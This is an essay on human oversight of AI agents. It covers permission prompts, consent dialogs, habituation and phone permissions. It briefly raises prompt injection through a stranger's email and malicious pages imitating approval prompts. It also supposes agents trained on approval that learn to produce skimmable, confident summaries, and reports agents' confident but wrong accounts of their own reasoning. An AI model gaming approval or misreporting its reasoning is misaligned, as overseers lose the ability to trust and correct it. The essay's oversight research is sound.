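# Can People Oversee AI Agents Through Controls They Have Never Used Before?

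## What it takes to oversee an agent

An AI agent is software built on a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email or running commands, toward a goal a person gave it. It can send a reply to a landlord, for example, whereas a chatbot can draft the reply and leave the person to send it. Large companies now offer agents to the general public. In September 2026, Meta released Muse, an agent that sends emails, books travel and makes payments, according to *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* (Revell, 2026). Paul (2026) reported in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* that Meta released it despite concerns inside the company about how it manages its access. Google's Gemini Spark can shop and book travel from the user's browser, where it has access to the sites the user is signed into, according to Google's *Ask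 Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

Agents make mistakes, and the usual remedy is human oversight, in which a person notices that the agent is doing or about to do something unwanted and can prevent, stop or undo it. That person is usually the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden falls almost entirely on users, while the mechanisms they would need are "virtually absent". Users do have a control interface, meaning any part of the product through which they supervise the agent, but most have had little practice with it.

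### Where a person can step in

Suppose Joan has a conference in Lisbon in May. She tells an agent to sort her inbox, book the trip and pay with her saved card.

Before the agent starts, Joan can set standing rules that allow, block or ask about a whole kind of action, such as "never delete mail" or "ask before any payment over €300". How reliably a rule holds depends on what enforces it. Code enforces the limits of a sandbox (a closed-off space in which the software runs), but a written instruction is read by a model, which may not follow it. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) found that people tend to overlook this difference. Some agents also present a plan that Joan can correct before they act.

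While the agent works, the user may get permission prompts, each asking her to allow or deny one action. Some products have an automated reviewer, a second model that checks each action, decides the easy cases and passes the rest to her. She can also follow the trace, which is the record of plans, steps, reasons and screenshots that the agent shows her. She can stop the agent or take over the browser herself.

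Afterwards she can read the record of what the agent did and undo some of what she dislikes. She can move an archived newsletter back to the inbox with one click, but she can't take back a sent message, and she may not be able to get a refund on a cheap fare.

People use these opportunities very unequally. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found oversight at four points: rules beforehand, joint planning, monitoring during the work and review at the end. The developers talked most about review. They rarely watched an agent at work, and when they did they mostly skimmed. The researchers suspect this was because the developers handed over small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so the pattern may not be general. Another reason not to apply it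 to Joan is that developers can usually inspect changed code before it goes into use, whereas a review at the end comes too late for some of what her agent does with landlords and airlines.

Not every product offers every control. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in mid-2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required the user's approval for every action that a permission setting covered. Its agent mode operates a remote browser, and they could not set any permissions for that browser.

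### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that human oversight is effective at reducing risk if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer can lack any one of these while having the other three.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Joan lacks it if she is notified that the agent is answering her landlord but cannot hold the message, even though she knows what is going on, is alert, and wants to stop it. A broken stop button, an example of what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", would not help her. Google warns in *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* that if a scheduled action runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended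 task. In *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of agents that browse the web, people who received privacy notifications but had no way to intervene reported anxiety and helplessness.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose the action that would avert it. For example, Joan might see a prompt that reads only "Share details with hotel?" when the details include a passport scan from an old email. Even if the Deny button works and she reads every word, she cannot tell that she should refuse. A trace of the agent's reasoning would help her only if it were accurate. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that his agent's explanations of its own reasoning were wrong about 10% of the time, and that they all sounded so confident that he could not tell which ones were wrong.

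Self-control requires being able to choose any of the available actions and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job supervising autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Joan has the same problem at the fortieth prompt of the evening. The prompt states plainly that the agent will send her passport scan, and she would object if she took that in, but she presses Allow before reading it. This weakening response to something seen repeatedly is called habituation, and research on it long predates agents. Software practitioners reported something similar in the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), where 25.2% of respondents said that their attention was limited or had declined over time.

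An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to do the job properly. Joan lacks them when she reads in a prompt that the agent will enter her colleagues' email addresses in a hotel's marketing form in return for a discount. She understands the prompt and could refuse, but she approves the action because she wants the discount.

The conditions are harder to separate than these cases suggest. When a system has worked well for months and its overseer stops checking, Sterz and colleagues accept that this could count as a lapse of self-control or a change in intentions. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave "sufficient" open, since overseeing an agent that sorts newsletters takes less knowledge than overseeing one that spends money. Their account is conceptual, and they say it will take considerable empirical research to work out which design features support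 which condition.

On their view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so if the prompt Joan approved concealed the passport scan, she was not responsible for sending the scan, whatever the log shows. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an "illusion of human control" in which people have the responsibility for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

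### When the overseer is the user

This work began with a different kind of overseer in mind from Joan, who installed an app and was never assigned to oversee anything. Sterz and colleagues write about factory robots and university admissions. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) build on the four conditions in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, and expect the role to go to domain experts or people trained to detect AI failures. For Gaube and colleagues, oversight "requires explicit assignment", with training and a place in an organisation. They do allow one person to be both user and overseer, but their example is a radiologist, who works within a hospital.

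The biggest change is in the standard for judging an action. Someone overseeing a radiologist can ask whether the diagnosis is right, but whether Joan's agent may send her passport details to a small travel agency depends on Joan. In a similar example from Michael and Roesner, a rule that lets passport data go only to recognised airlines would frustrate a user who books through a specialist service, and would be too loose for one who never wants to share the data. So an outsider often cannot tell from the action alone whether it was overreach, meaning that it went beyond what the user asked for or authorized.

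That gives Joan an advantage over any professional, since she knows what she wants, though she may only work it out once she sees what the agent has done. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people build or analyse spreadsheets with an agent. When the agent started without a planning stage, participants voiced over 41% of their requirements only after seeing its edits. That is a normal way to work on a spreadsheet, but it is expensive when the agent is buying a non-refundable ticket.

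Intentions change too. Sterz and colleagues worry about role conflicts, such as a personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and check the hiring software for unfairness. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the overseer from whoever benefits from the output, along with rotation, shifts and training. Joan is both the overseer and the person who benefits, and checking takes up time she hoped to save. A practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that following an agent too closely turns a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

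Calling her negligent for that would be harsh. If only her own money is at stake, letting some errors through for the sake of convenience can be sensible, and her intentions then fit the role well enough. But the colleagues whose addresses went into the marketing form never agreed to that trade-off, so the condition still applies in full where they are affected.

### Two kinds of unfamiliarity

Sterz and colleagues assume that an overseer has certain basic knowledge, "such as what a stop button is". With agents, this assumption can fail in two ways.

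Joan may never have used the control before. A pane for reordering the steps of an agent's plan is new to most people, and so is a rule that governs what software may do in their name next week. Or she may know the control well but be unable to predict what the system will do. She has pressed hundreds of "Allow" buttons, which are a familiar default, a control that people expect, ask for or respond to by habit because earlier products had it.

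Joan does not know what the permission covers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why granting permission to an agent differs from granting it to an app. Granting permission when installing an app assumes that the app's needs are already known. An agent mostly decides what to do while it runs, using input from its tools, so the data it will need to book a flight may not be knowable in advance. Michael and Roesner add that agents are nondeterministic, have an "arbitrary range of actions" and cannot fully separate instructions from data. If Joan gives an agent access to her inbox, a stranger's email may contain text that the agent treats as an instruction. An ordinary mail program can display the same email without acting on that text.

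People probably notice this kind of unfamiliarity less than they notice a strange control. A strange control tends to make people hesitate or look for help, and designers expect this. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the parts of their planning tool to participants, but not the plain chat interface. Designers are unlikely to explain a button as familiar as "Allow". When Joan presses it, the task moves on as it always has. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that users formed their ideas of an agent more from outcomes than from clear cues in the product. Some believed they had to give the agent one step at a time, but quickly learned otherwise when it treated the first step as the whole task. A mistaken idea of what "Allow" permits may produce no surprise for months, and each harmless booking seems to confirm it. This is an inference from how people learn, and a direct test would have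 to compare what users think they have allowed with what the agent can then do.

### Approving, catching and feeling in control

People judging whether oversight works can easily confuse three quantities. The approval rate is the share of permission prompts that users accept, whether or not the action was safe. The catch rate is the share of harmful or unauthorized actions that the overseer stops. Perceived control is how much control people say they have.

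Suppose Joan's agent shows her 100 prompts in a month, 2 of them for harmful actions, and she approves 97. Her three refusals may include both harmful actions or neither. The table compares those two cases with a user who refuses everything.

| | Harmful actions refused (of 2) | Safe actions refused (of 98) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan, if she caught both | 2 | 1 | 97% | 100% |
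| Joan, if she caught neither | 0 | 3 | 97% | 0% |
| A user who refuses everything | 2 | 98 | 0% | 100% |

If 2% of prompts are harmful, the share of refusals equals 0.02 times the catch rate plus 0.98 times the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe actions refused. If the false-alarm rate stays the same, going from catching no harmful actions to catching all of them lowers the approval rate by only two percentage points. This difference shrinks as harm becomes rarer, so the approval rate becomes a weaker measure of how much harm people catch.

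The user who refuses everything shows why the catch rate needs company as well. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people check AI output, warns that scoring only the errors caught "rewards suspicion". It uses a measure from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling signals from noise:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(catch rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

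Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, and a d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell harmful from safe. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would make d′ infinite, so the usual correction adds one half to the number refused and one to the total. With this correction, Joan scores about 3.1 if she caught both harmful actions and about 0.8 if she caught neither. The 0.8 looks better than guessing only because of the correction, so two harmful actions are too few to measure anyone's performance.

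Catch rates are harder to measure in real use, because nobody has labelled the harmful prompts. A company can count approvals from its own logs, but it also needs to know which actions were unwanted. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the user finds them. They also warn that if developers treat approval as a sign of success and train agents on it, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans that tired people approve.

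People can feel more or less in control than their performance suggests. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. In each emergency the screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them selectable. People with a single option chose correctly most often, yet they felt less responsible for a crash and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the outcome. Their view was reasonable, because the AI had already removed the wrong answers.

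In the spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues, 14 of the 24 participants spoke well of being able to edit the agent's plan directly in the planning pane, but only 2 did so. The finished workbooks had much the same features with the planning mode as without it. An unused control may still be worth having in case something goes wrong, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone would have caught a harmful step in the plan.

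## Consent dialogs that people accept because they look familiar

Before Joan installed an agent, most of the Allow buttons she pressed were on cookie notices, software installers and other dialogs that blocked something she wanted. Experiments on such dialogs, some with tens of thousands of people, show what habits a new user of an agent is likely to already have.

### The polite request that lowered consent

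In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. The versions varied, among other things, how polite the request was, the button text and the default button. About half of the users agreed, and the default button made a difference of around five percentage points, according to Machuletz and Böhme's *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (2019). If the twelve groups were equal in size, each had about 6,700 people, and chance alone would rarely separate two of them by more than 1.7 percentage points. Böhme and Köpsell could therefore detect quite small effects of wording.

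People consented less often when a dialog asked politely or when its button text suggested that the decision was voluntary. The effect of politeness surprised the researchers, because social psychologists had found that it makes people more likely to comply. They attributed the result to end-user licence agreements (EULAs), the long texts that people must accept before they can install a program. They argued that years of EULAs had taught people that they can't continue until they accept, so the more a dialog resembled a EULA, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. Polite wording and buttons that offered a real choice made the dialog look less like a EULA.

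The explanation distinguishes systematic processing, in which a person weighs what the text says, from heuristic processing, in which they respond to a cue such as the general look of the box. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of people accept by reflex, the other 60% read the dialog, and 20% of those readers accept. Total consent is 52%. A politer version might persuade 23% of readers, but if it also cuts the share who accept by reflex to 30%, total consent falls to 46%. Böhme and Köpsell inferred this pattern from their data, with a small positive effect of politeness outweighed by a larger loss of automatic acceptance.

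A click does not show whether the person read anything, so Böhme and Köpsell used response time and use of the online help as indirect signs of reading. Neither sign is reliable for one person, since someone who has seen the question before can answer quickly and mean it, and a slow answer may come from someone who left the room. With thousands of people per version, these individual differences should roughly cancel out.

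Consent may also have fallen because a button that presents the decision as voluntary shows people that they can refuse. Some of those who refused may have been careful readers who had just learned this. When Machuletz and Böhme later questioned students who had agreed to at least one use of cookies, only 32% said they had known that they could decline them all. Both explanations may be partly right, and under either one, people had been accepting because they assumed that such a box required it.

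### A habit of getting rid of the box

European law requires websites to ask before storing cookies they do not strictly need. The resulting notices let researchers vary much more than wording. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments on a German shopping site with 82,890 visitors in all. They measured effects with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

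The first experiment varied the notice's position on the screen. When it was in the bottom left corner, 37.1% of visitors interacted with it, compared with 2.9% when it was a bar along the top (V = 0.31). The researchers suspect that the corner notice covered text people were trying to read. The third experiment replaced "cookies" with "your data" in some versions of the notice and removed the link to the privacy policy in others. The wording had a very small effect (V = 0.08), and the link had no significant effect.

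The second experiment, on choices and nudges, had the largest effect (V = 0.50). Some notices listed categories of cookies with a checkbox for each. When the researchers ticked every box in advance, around 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything. When they left the boxes empty, fewer than 0.1% did. Most visitors never answered. Among those who either accepted or declined everything, 83.6% accepted with ticked boxes and 0.16% with empty ones. The corresponding rates in records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies such notices to websites, were 98.8% and 5.6% across about three million decisions.

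These figures are hard to explain by a habit of saying yes. A visitor who wants to get rid of the notice presses the button and leaves the boxes as they are, which gives full consent on one notice and none on the other. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked the notice said they did so because it annoyed them, 16 thought the site would not work otherwise, and 13 named habit. Only 110 visitors answered the survey, and people may not recognise their own habits, but annoyance fits the behaviour well. The EULA reflex that Böhme and Köpsell described could be a special case of wanting the notice gone, since the quickest way past a licence agreement is to accept it.

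Website owners often make accepting the quickest way through a consent notice. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the notices on 680 popular British websites against three minimal conditions drawn from European data protection law. Consent had to be an explicit act, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button, and where one existed it was usually a page deeper than "accept all".

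Nouwens and colleagues had 40 people install a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to their ordinary browsing. Each person responded to each of eight designs four times. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised acceptance by 22 percentage points on pop-ups that blocked the page (95% confidence interval 15 to 29) and by 23 on banners that did not. Listing the companies that would receive the data, with a control for each, lowered acceptance by 20 points. But people used such controls to consent to a specific set of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 responses, and they stayed on the first page 93% of the time.

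The sample was small, young and mostly university-educated, but a different team also found that hiding options had a strong effect. In *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) ran an experiment with a browser extension. Of the manipulative designs they tested, putting the options behind an extra click increased consent the most. They also found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time when nothing in the design pushed them to. Some people may not mind cookies, so a high acceptance rate is poor evidence that people acted against their wishes.

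### Accepting more than one meant to

Machuletz and Böhme came closer to measuring unwanted consent. They told 150 computer science students in Austria and Germany that they were testing a flight search site, which showed each student one of three cookie dialogs. One dialog, copied from a real airline's design, had an empty checkbox for each of three purposes and a bright yellow button labelled "Select all and confirm" next to a grey "Confirm selection" button. The yellow button accepted all three purposes, whatever the student had ticked. A control group saw the same checkboxes without the yellow button.

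| | With the yellow button (50 students) | Without it (52 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted all three purposes | 54.0% | 23.1% |
| Accepted none | 32.0% | 50.0% |
| Recalled their choice correctly | 73.5% | 90.0% |
| Average rating of the site as deceptive (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Rise in regret once told what they had accepted (1 to 5 scale) | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The rise in regret was statistically significant with the yellow button (Cohen's d, the size of the change in standard deviations, was 0.40) but not without it, so Machuletz and Böhme attribute the regret to the button. This inference is a little hasty, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not establish that the groups differ. The recall figures are more persuasive, as is the behaviour of 19 students who ticked at least one box and then pressed the yellow button, which overrode their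 choices.

In the third group, 48 students saw the yellow button with a single checkbox. Their median response time was 3.2 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for students who saw the yellow button with three checkboxes, but only 61% of the third group recalled their choice correctly. Shortening a prompt may lead people to dismiss it sooner without making them more likely to read it.

### What repetition does to attention

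Böhme and Köpsell's users responded to the dialog's resemblance to ones they already knew, so they could accept it by reflex the first time they saw it. Habituation takes repetition, but it can start very early. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, repeatedly showed people security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second showing and kept falling with later ones.

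A familiar picture may take less effort to recognise, so a weaker response in the visual areas does not prove that a person would miss a danger. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week and found that attention declined over the week but recovered at least partly between days. They then measured behaviour for three weeks as participants installed phone apps, and found that participants heeded permission warnings less and less.

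Both teams also tried "polymorphic" warnings, which look different each time they appear. Attention to these fell more slowly than attention to unchanging warnings. At the end of the three-week experiment, people still heeded the changing warnings at a high rate, though less than at the start.

Varying the look of approval prompts may also help fraudsters. A reader commenting on Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018) objected that fraudsters already imitate warnings, and that people used to warnings of every shape will find the fakes harder to spot. The objection has some force for agents that browse the web, because a malicious page could display its own approval prompt. An agent's maker could keep the prompt's frame constant and vary only its contents, but that would make the prompts less novel.

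Another approach is to make people do something with the content before they can continue. A second commenter had people type a job's name before deleting it, and recalled one mistake in three years, when someone who meant to delete a secondary job deleted the primary one. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how typing a name guards against a careless click and does much less for a person who has the wrong job in mind. These steps also take time. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), a randomised experiment, found that people spent longer reviewing a privacy policy under the more structured and paced designs. An extra ten seconds would matter little for one payment, but over forty prompts in an evening it would add nearly seven minutes.

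Prompts also compete for the user's attention. Böhme (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, argued that every false alarm or needless request harms everyone else who depends on the same person's attention. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality, and pollution is the standard example. A company loses little by adding an unnecessary prompt, but the user then has less attention left for the next company's warning. On this view, cookie notices have already reduced the attention Joan gives her agent's prompts, and the agent's own routine prompts reduce it further.

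### How much of this applies to agents

The effects of layout should carry over best, because they depend little on what the dialog is about. If an agent's permission prompt has a bright Allow button and puts Deny behind a menu, users will probably approve more actions than if the two buttons were equally prominent. If the important detail is under "Show more", most users will not see it. In the flight search experiment, 8.7% of students opened the details. The 22-point effect in the study by Nouwens and colleagues came from pop-ups about tracking, so it is not a reliable estimate for a prompt about deleting a folder.

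Answering by reflex is probably more dangerous with agents than with cookie notices. The choice in a cookie notice is nearly the same every time, so someone who has already decided whether to allow tracking loses little by answering without reading. An agent's prompts can look alike even when the actions they authorize differ enormously. Joan might approve thirty requests to archive newsletters and then, in the same box with the same buttons, a request to email her passport scan.

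People also often lose more by refusing an agent's request than by declining cookies. Of the 94 people who told Utz and colleagues what they thought would happen if they declined cookies, 28 wrongly expected to lose access to the site. But Joan would often be right to expect her agent to stop booking the trip if she presses Deny. A website funded by advertising profits directly when people accept, whereas an agent's maker has good reason to fear a news story about deleted files. But users also have their own reason to accept. Several of the people Nouwens and colleagues questioned complained that the pop-ups got in the way of what they were trying to do, and an agent's user wants the task finished too.

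The main reason to expect users of agents to be more careful is that they can lose something they will miss. A wrong payment appears on a bank statement, whereas almost nobody notices a consequence of accepting a cookie. In experiments, the prospect of losing money changes how people respond to security dialogs, so Joan may well slow down for a prompt that includes a sum of money. It is less clear that she will slow down for one that doesn't mention money, such as a request to "update" a folder when the update overwrites her only copy. If such losses are rare, people will also be slow to learn from them.

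*Improving Computer Security Dialogs* points out that people take risks more readily in a laboratory experiment than in daily life, so researchers who test this will have to give participants something real to lose. They will also need to use actions with a known right answer. The consent experiments had none, so Böhme and Köpsell could measure how often people approved, but not how often they caught a request they should have refused or whether the additional refusals were good ones.

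A direct test could give people an agent that works on their own files or money and asks them to approve many safe actions and a few unauthorized ones. The requests would appear either in the style of a licence agreement or in an unfamiliar format. If people approved more of both safe and unauthorized actions in the familiar format, but d′, the measure of how well they tell harmful from safe, stayed the same, the format would have made them more lenient without making them worse judges. A more neutral design, such as better-balanced buttons, might be enough to correct that. If d′ fell towards zero, people would have stopped using the content of the prompt, and such a design would not help much.

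## Phone and browser permissions, the design that agents borrowed

Phone permissions are closer to what an agent needs than cookie notices, which cover only one website's tracking. A single answer on a phone lets software use someone's location, contacts or text messages repeatedly. Many agents offer choices that phone users will recognise, such as "always", "once" and "never". Phone makers have tried two main ways of asking for permission, and researchers have measured how well each works.

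### A list before installation

Before version 6.0, Android listed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation. Users could accept the whole list or do without the app. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install a coupon app on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, leaving out one person who had never installed an app unaided, 4 of 24 looked at the list, 10 knew about it but didn't look, and 10 didn't know it was there. Two of the 10 who didn't know about the list thought the screen was legal terms and had never read it, much as one would expect from Böhme and Köpsell's work on licence agreements.

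Reading the list would not have helped most people much. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The marking was strict, since a question with two right answers counted only if the respondent ticked both and nothing else. But some mistakes were serious. Android put the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and while 30 people thought it let an app make calls, 27 thought it let the app charge their credit card. Even the researchers discovered only after writing the quiz that any app could view the phone's photos without any permission.

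People also struggle to tell from a list of permissions what an app *cannot* do. The researchers asked the laboratory participants whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge, and 9 of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. To answer "no" with confidence, a person must know that Android has a separate permission for sending texts and notice that it is missing from the list.

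In the survey, 56.7% of respondents said they had refused an app because of its permissions. In the laboratory, only 5 of 25 participants could give details of such a refusal, and two of those five understood permissions very poorly.

### One answer for every later use

Apple's iOS instead asked the user when an app first tried to use something like the phone's location, and Android 6.0 adopted the same approach. The request appears while the user is doing something, which gives a clue to why the app is requesting the data. The phone then applies the user's answer whenever that app requests the same permission again.

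Apps make those later requests very often. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week and logged 27 million requests, over 100,000 per person per day. For three quarters of the requests, the user had no clear sign that the app was running, and for 60% the screen was off. Requests for the twelve permissions that the researchers considered sensitive enough for a prompt still came about 213 times an hour, so prompting the user every time would be impractical.

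At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used one of these permissions. They would have blocked 35% of 423 requests, including 29% of those from visible apps and 43% of those from hidden ones. Some people judged the same app and permission twice, and their two answers matched only 51.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 83.5% when the app was visible both times or hidden both times.

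This suggested asking once for visible use and once for hidden use, but doing so did not help in a larger study. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, they used a phone prompt to ask participants whether they would have allowed a request that had just occurred. Participants wanted to deny 60% of 4,224 requests. The researchers then treated each person's first answer as a rule and checked it against that person's later answers. The table gives the median share of decisions that each policy predicted correctly.

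| Policy | People whose answers varied (47%) | People who allowed or denied nearly everything (53%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything once the app is installed | 44.1% | 6.0% | 25.0% |
| Ask once per app and permission | 64.5% | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| Ask separately for visible and hidden use | 64.3% | 92.9% | 83.3% |

Asking at first use worked far better than relying on permission given at installation, but its overall accuracy of 84.6% overstates how well it worked. Just over half of the participants gave nearly the same answer to every request, so almost any of their answers would have predicted the rest. For participants whose answers varied, the first answer failed to predict later ones more than a third of the time.

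Refusing also had no consequences for these participants, because the researchers had told them that their answers would not affect the apps. The researchers expect people to refuse less often if their answers have real consequences, and many of those who denied everything to become more selective. If so, those people's first answers would also become worse guides to their later ones.

### What a permission leaves out

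A permission names a resource, such as location, but people mostly judge a use of that resource by who gets the information, for what purpose and when. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why these details matter. It defines privacy as information flowing the way the norms of the setting lead people to expect, rather than as secrecy. A patient expects her test results to reach her doctor, but sending them to her employer would violate her privacy. To judge a flow, one needs to know whose information it is, what kind it is, who sends and receives it, for what purpose and on what terms.

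A phone permission specifies only which app gets access and to what kind of data. Wijesekera and colleagues give the example of a driver who may be happy to let Google Maps track her while it gives directions, but not while it runs in the background. The app and the data are the same in both cases, but the app's role has changed. In the 2015 study, one participant was playing Solitaire when Spotify scanned for nearby WiFi networks, which can reveal a phone's location. That person could not have learned from a permission labelled "location" why a music app was scanning.

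The researchers' statistical models fit this account reasonably well. In the 2015 data, knowing whether the app was visible improved predictions of what people would block while the screen was on, but knowing the type of permission did not. The type mattered more when the screen was off, perhaps because people then had little else to judge by. When Wijesekera and colleagues asked people why they would block a request, the most common reason was that it seemed irrelevant to what the app did (79 of 149 cases). In another 49, people cited the sensitivity of the data, so the type of resource had some influence too.

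### Sharing one photo

Suppose Joan's suitcase arrives broken and she needs to add a photo to her claim in the airline's app. She taps "Add photo" and sees a prompt to allow the app to access her photos. She presses Allow because she wants to send a photo. The app can now read all 4,000 pictures on her phone, including one of her passport, and it can still do so next month.

With a picker, "Add photo" opens an operating system window whose contents the app cannot read. Joan scrolls to the suitcase and taps it, and the operating system passes that one file to the app. She may carelessly send the wrong picture, but she is much less likely to expose the whole library by reflex, because the app receives nothing until she chooses a photo. Neither method limits what the airline does with the photo afterwards.

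*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended this idea to cameras, location, the clipboard and other resources. An app leaves a space on its screen, and the operating system puts its own button there. Pressing the camera button both takes a picture and permits the app to receive it. To make sure that a person saw the button and pressed it, the system stops the app from drawing over the button, keeps the button inactive until it has been fully visible for 200 milliseconds, and accepts only input from a physical device such as a touchscreen.

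The researchers examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 62% of 143 uses of such resources followed directly from something the user did. Only five apps needed permanent access. The design also fits what people already assume. In a survey of 186 people, most of them men, the majority thought an app could not, and should not be able to, use the camera before they pressed the relevant button. A dishonest developer could still trick people, for example by using location buttons as the circles in a game of noughts and crosses.

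Browser makers have come to similar conclusions. *You Probably Don’t Need a Permission Prompt*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, advises people who design new browser features. It objects that websites decide when to show prompts, often as soon as the page opens, when visitors have no idea why. Some requests are also very hard to explain. A request for the list of fonts on a computer may sound harmless, but the list can help identify that computer across the web. The document suggests that the browser instead show the fonts itself and tell the site only which one the visitor picked.

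The same guidance still allows prompts for location, camera, microphone and notifications, because people know what these features are for and how a site could abuse them. But many prompts may interrupt people for little benefit. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Chrome experiment in which a quieter prompt reduced unwanted interruptions and barely changed how often people granted permission.

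### When the agent chooses the action

Designers can easily reuse permission prompts for agents, since almost any action can be put in a box with two buttons, but asking at first use has the same weakness there. If Joan tells her agent that it may always send email, she permits both a reply to her landlord and a passport scan sent to a stranger. First answers were unreliable for many phone users even when the app and the kind of data stayed the same. First answers will probably be less reliable for agents, because the recipient, contents and purpose can all change from one email to the next.

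A phone's prompt usually names a resource, but an agent's prompt can describe a use. "Send your passport scan to the hotel to complete check-in?" includes the data, the recipient and the purpose. If the stated purpose is true, Joan can compare the request with what she expects of a hotel. But a reason can persuade people whether or not it is good. In an iOS study cited by Wijesekera and colleagues, Tan and colleagues found that people granted requests more often when developers added an explanation.

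Pickers are harder to adapt to agents. When Joan tapped the photo of her suitcase, the tap showed what she wanted to share. When she tells an agent to book her trip, the agent may work out an hour later that the hotel requires identification, find a scan of her passport in her inbox and attach it. Joan does nothing at that point to show that she permits this. Her original request authorizes something, but she didn't mention her passport in it.

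Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) had already identified this limit in phones in *How to Ask For Permission*. They sorted 83 phone permissions by the least intrusive mechanism that would work. They would grant 55% automatically, because the actions were easy to undo or merely annoying if abused. Another 23% could use pickers, review screens or system buttons, 16% needed prompts, and 6% needed approval at installation. They noted that pickers and buttons cannot cover actions the user did not initiate, such as a security app's response to malware. If agents initiated every action in the 23% group, the share of permissions needing a prompt or advance approval could rise from 22% to as much as 45%. The actual share would be lower, since users can still correct some actions, such as a new calendar entry, before they take effect.

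Agents that operate a browser also click buttons themselves. Roesner and colleagues' system relies on distinguishing a person's clicks from those generated by software, and Chromium's *permissions for powerful web platform features* proposes a user gesture, such as a click, as part of the minimum for powerful new features. If a browser treats the agent's click as Joan's, the click no longer shows what she wants, but if it doesn't, the agent has to stop and wait for her.

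It may be worthwhile for the agent to stop and ask when it needs a passport scan. It could tell Joan that the hotel wants identification and open a file picker, so that she chooses the document herself. This would interrupt her as much as a prompt would, but she could not get through it just by pressing Allow. She could also attach the scan when she first gives the agent the task, if she knows that the hotel will want it. Both methods protect her only if the agent cannot already read the scan, as it could if the scan were in her inbox and she had connected the whole inbox.

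None of this helps if the airline cancels Joan's flight at three in the morning and the agent has ten minutes to claim the last seat on another one. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends authorizing background use separately from use that follows a person's actions, and Roesner and colleagues proposed buttons for granting access at set times or places. With either approach, Joan has to decide before she knows which flight, what price or whose data will be involved, much as Android users did when they read the permission list at installation.

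## What controls people ask for when the technology is new

Designers created the permission prompts and pickers that people know from their phones. Researchers could look for controls that suit agents better by asking the people who will use them. But people asked to invent a control for a new device tend to propose one they know from an old device. Researchers call this legacy bias, and most of the evidence for it comes from studies of gestures.

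### How people invent a command

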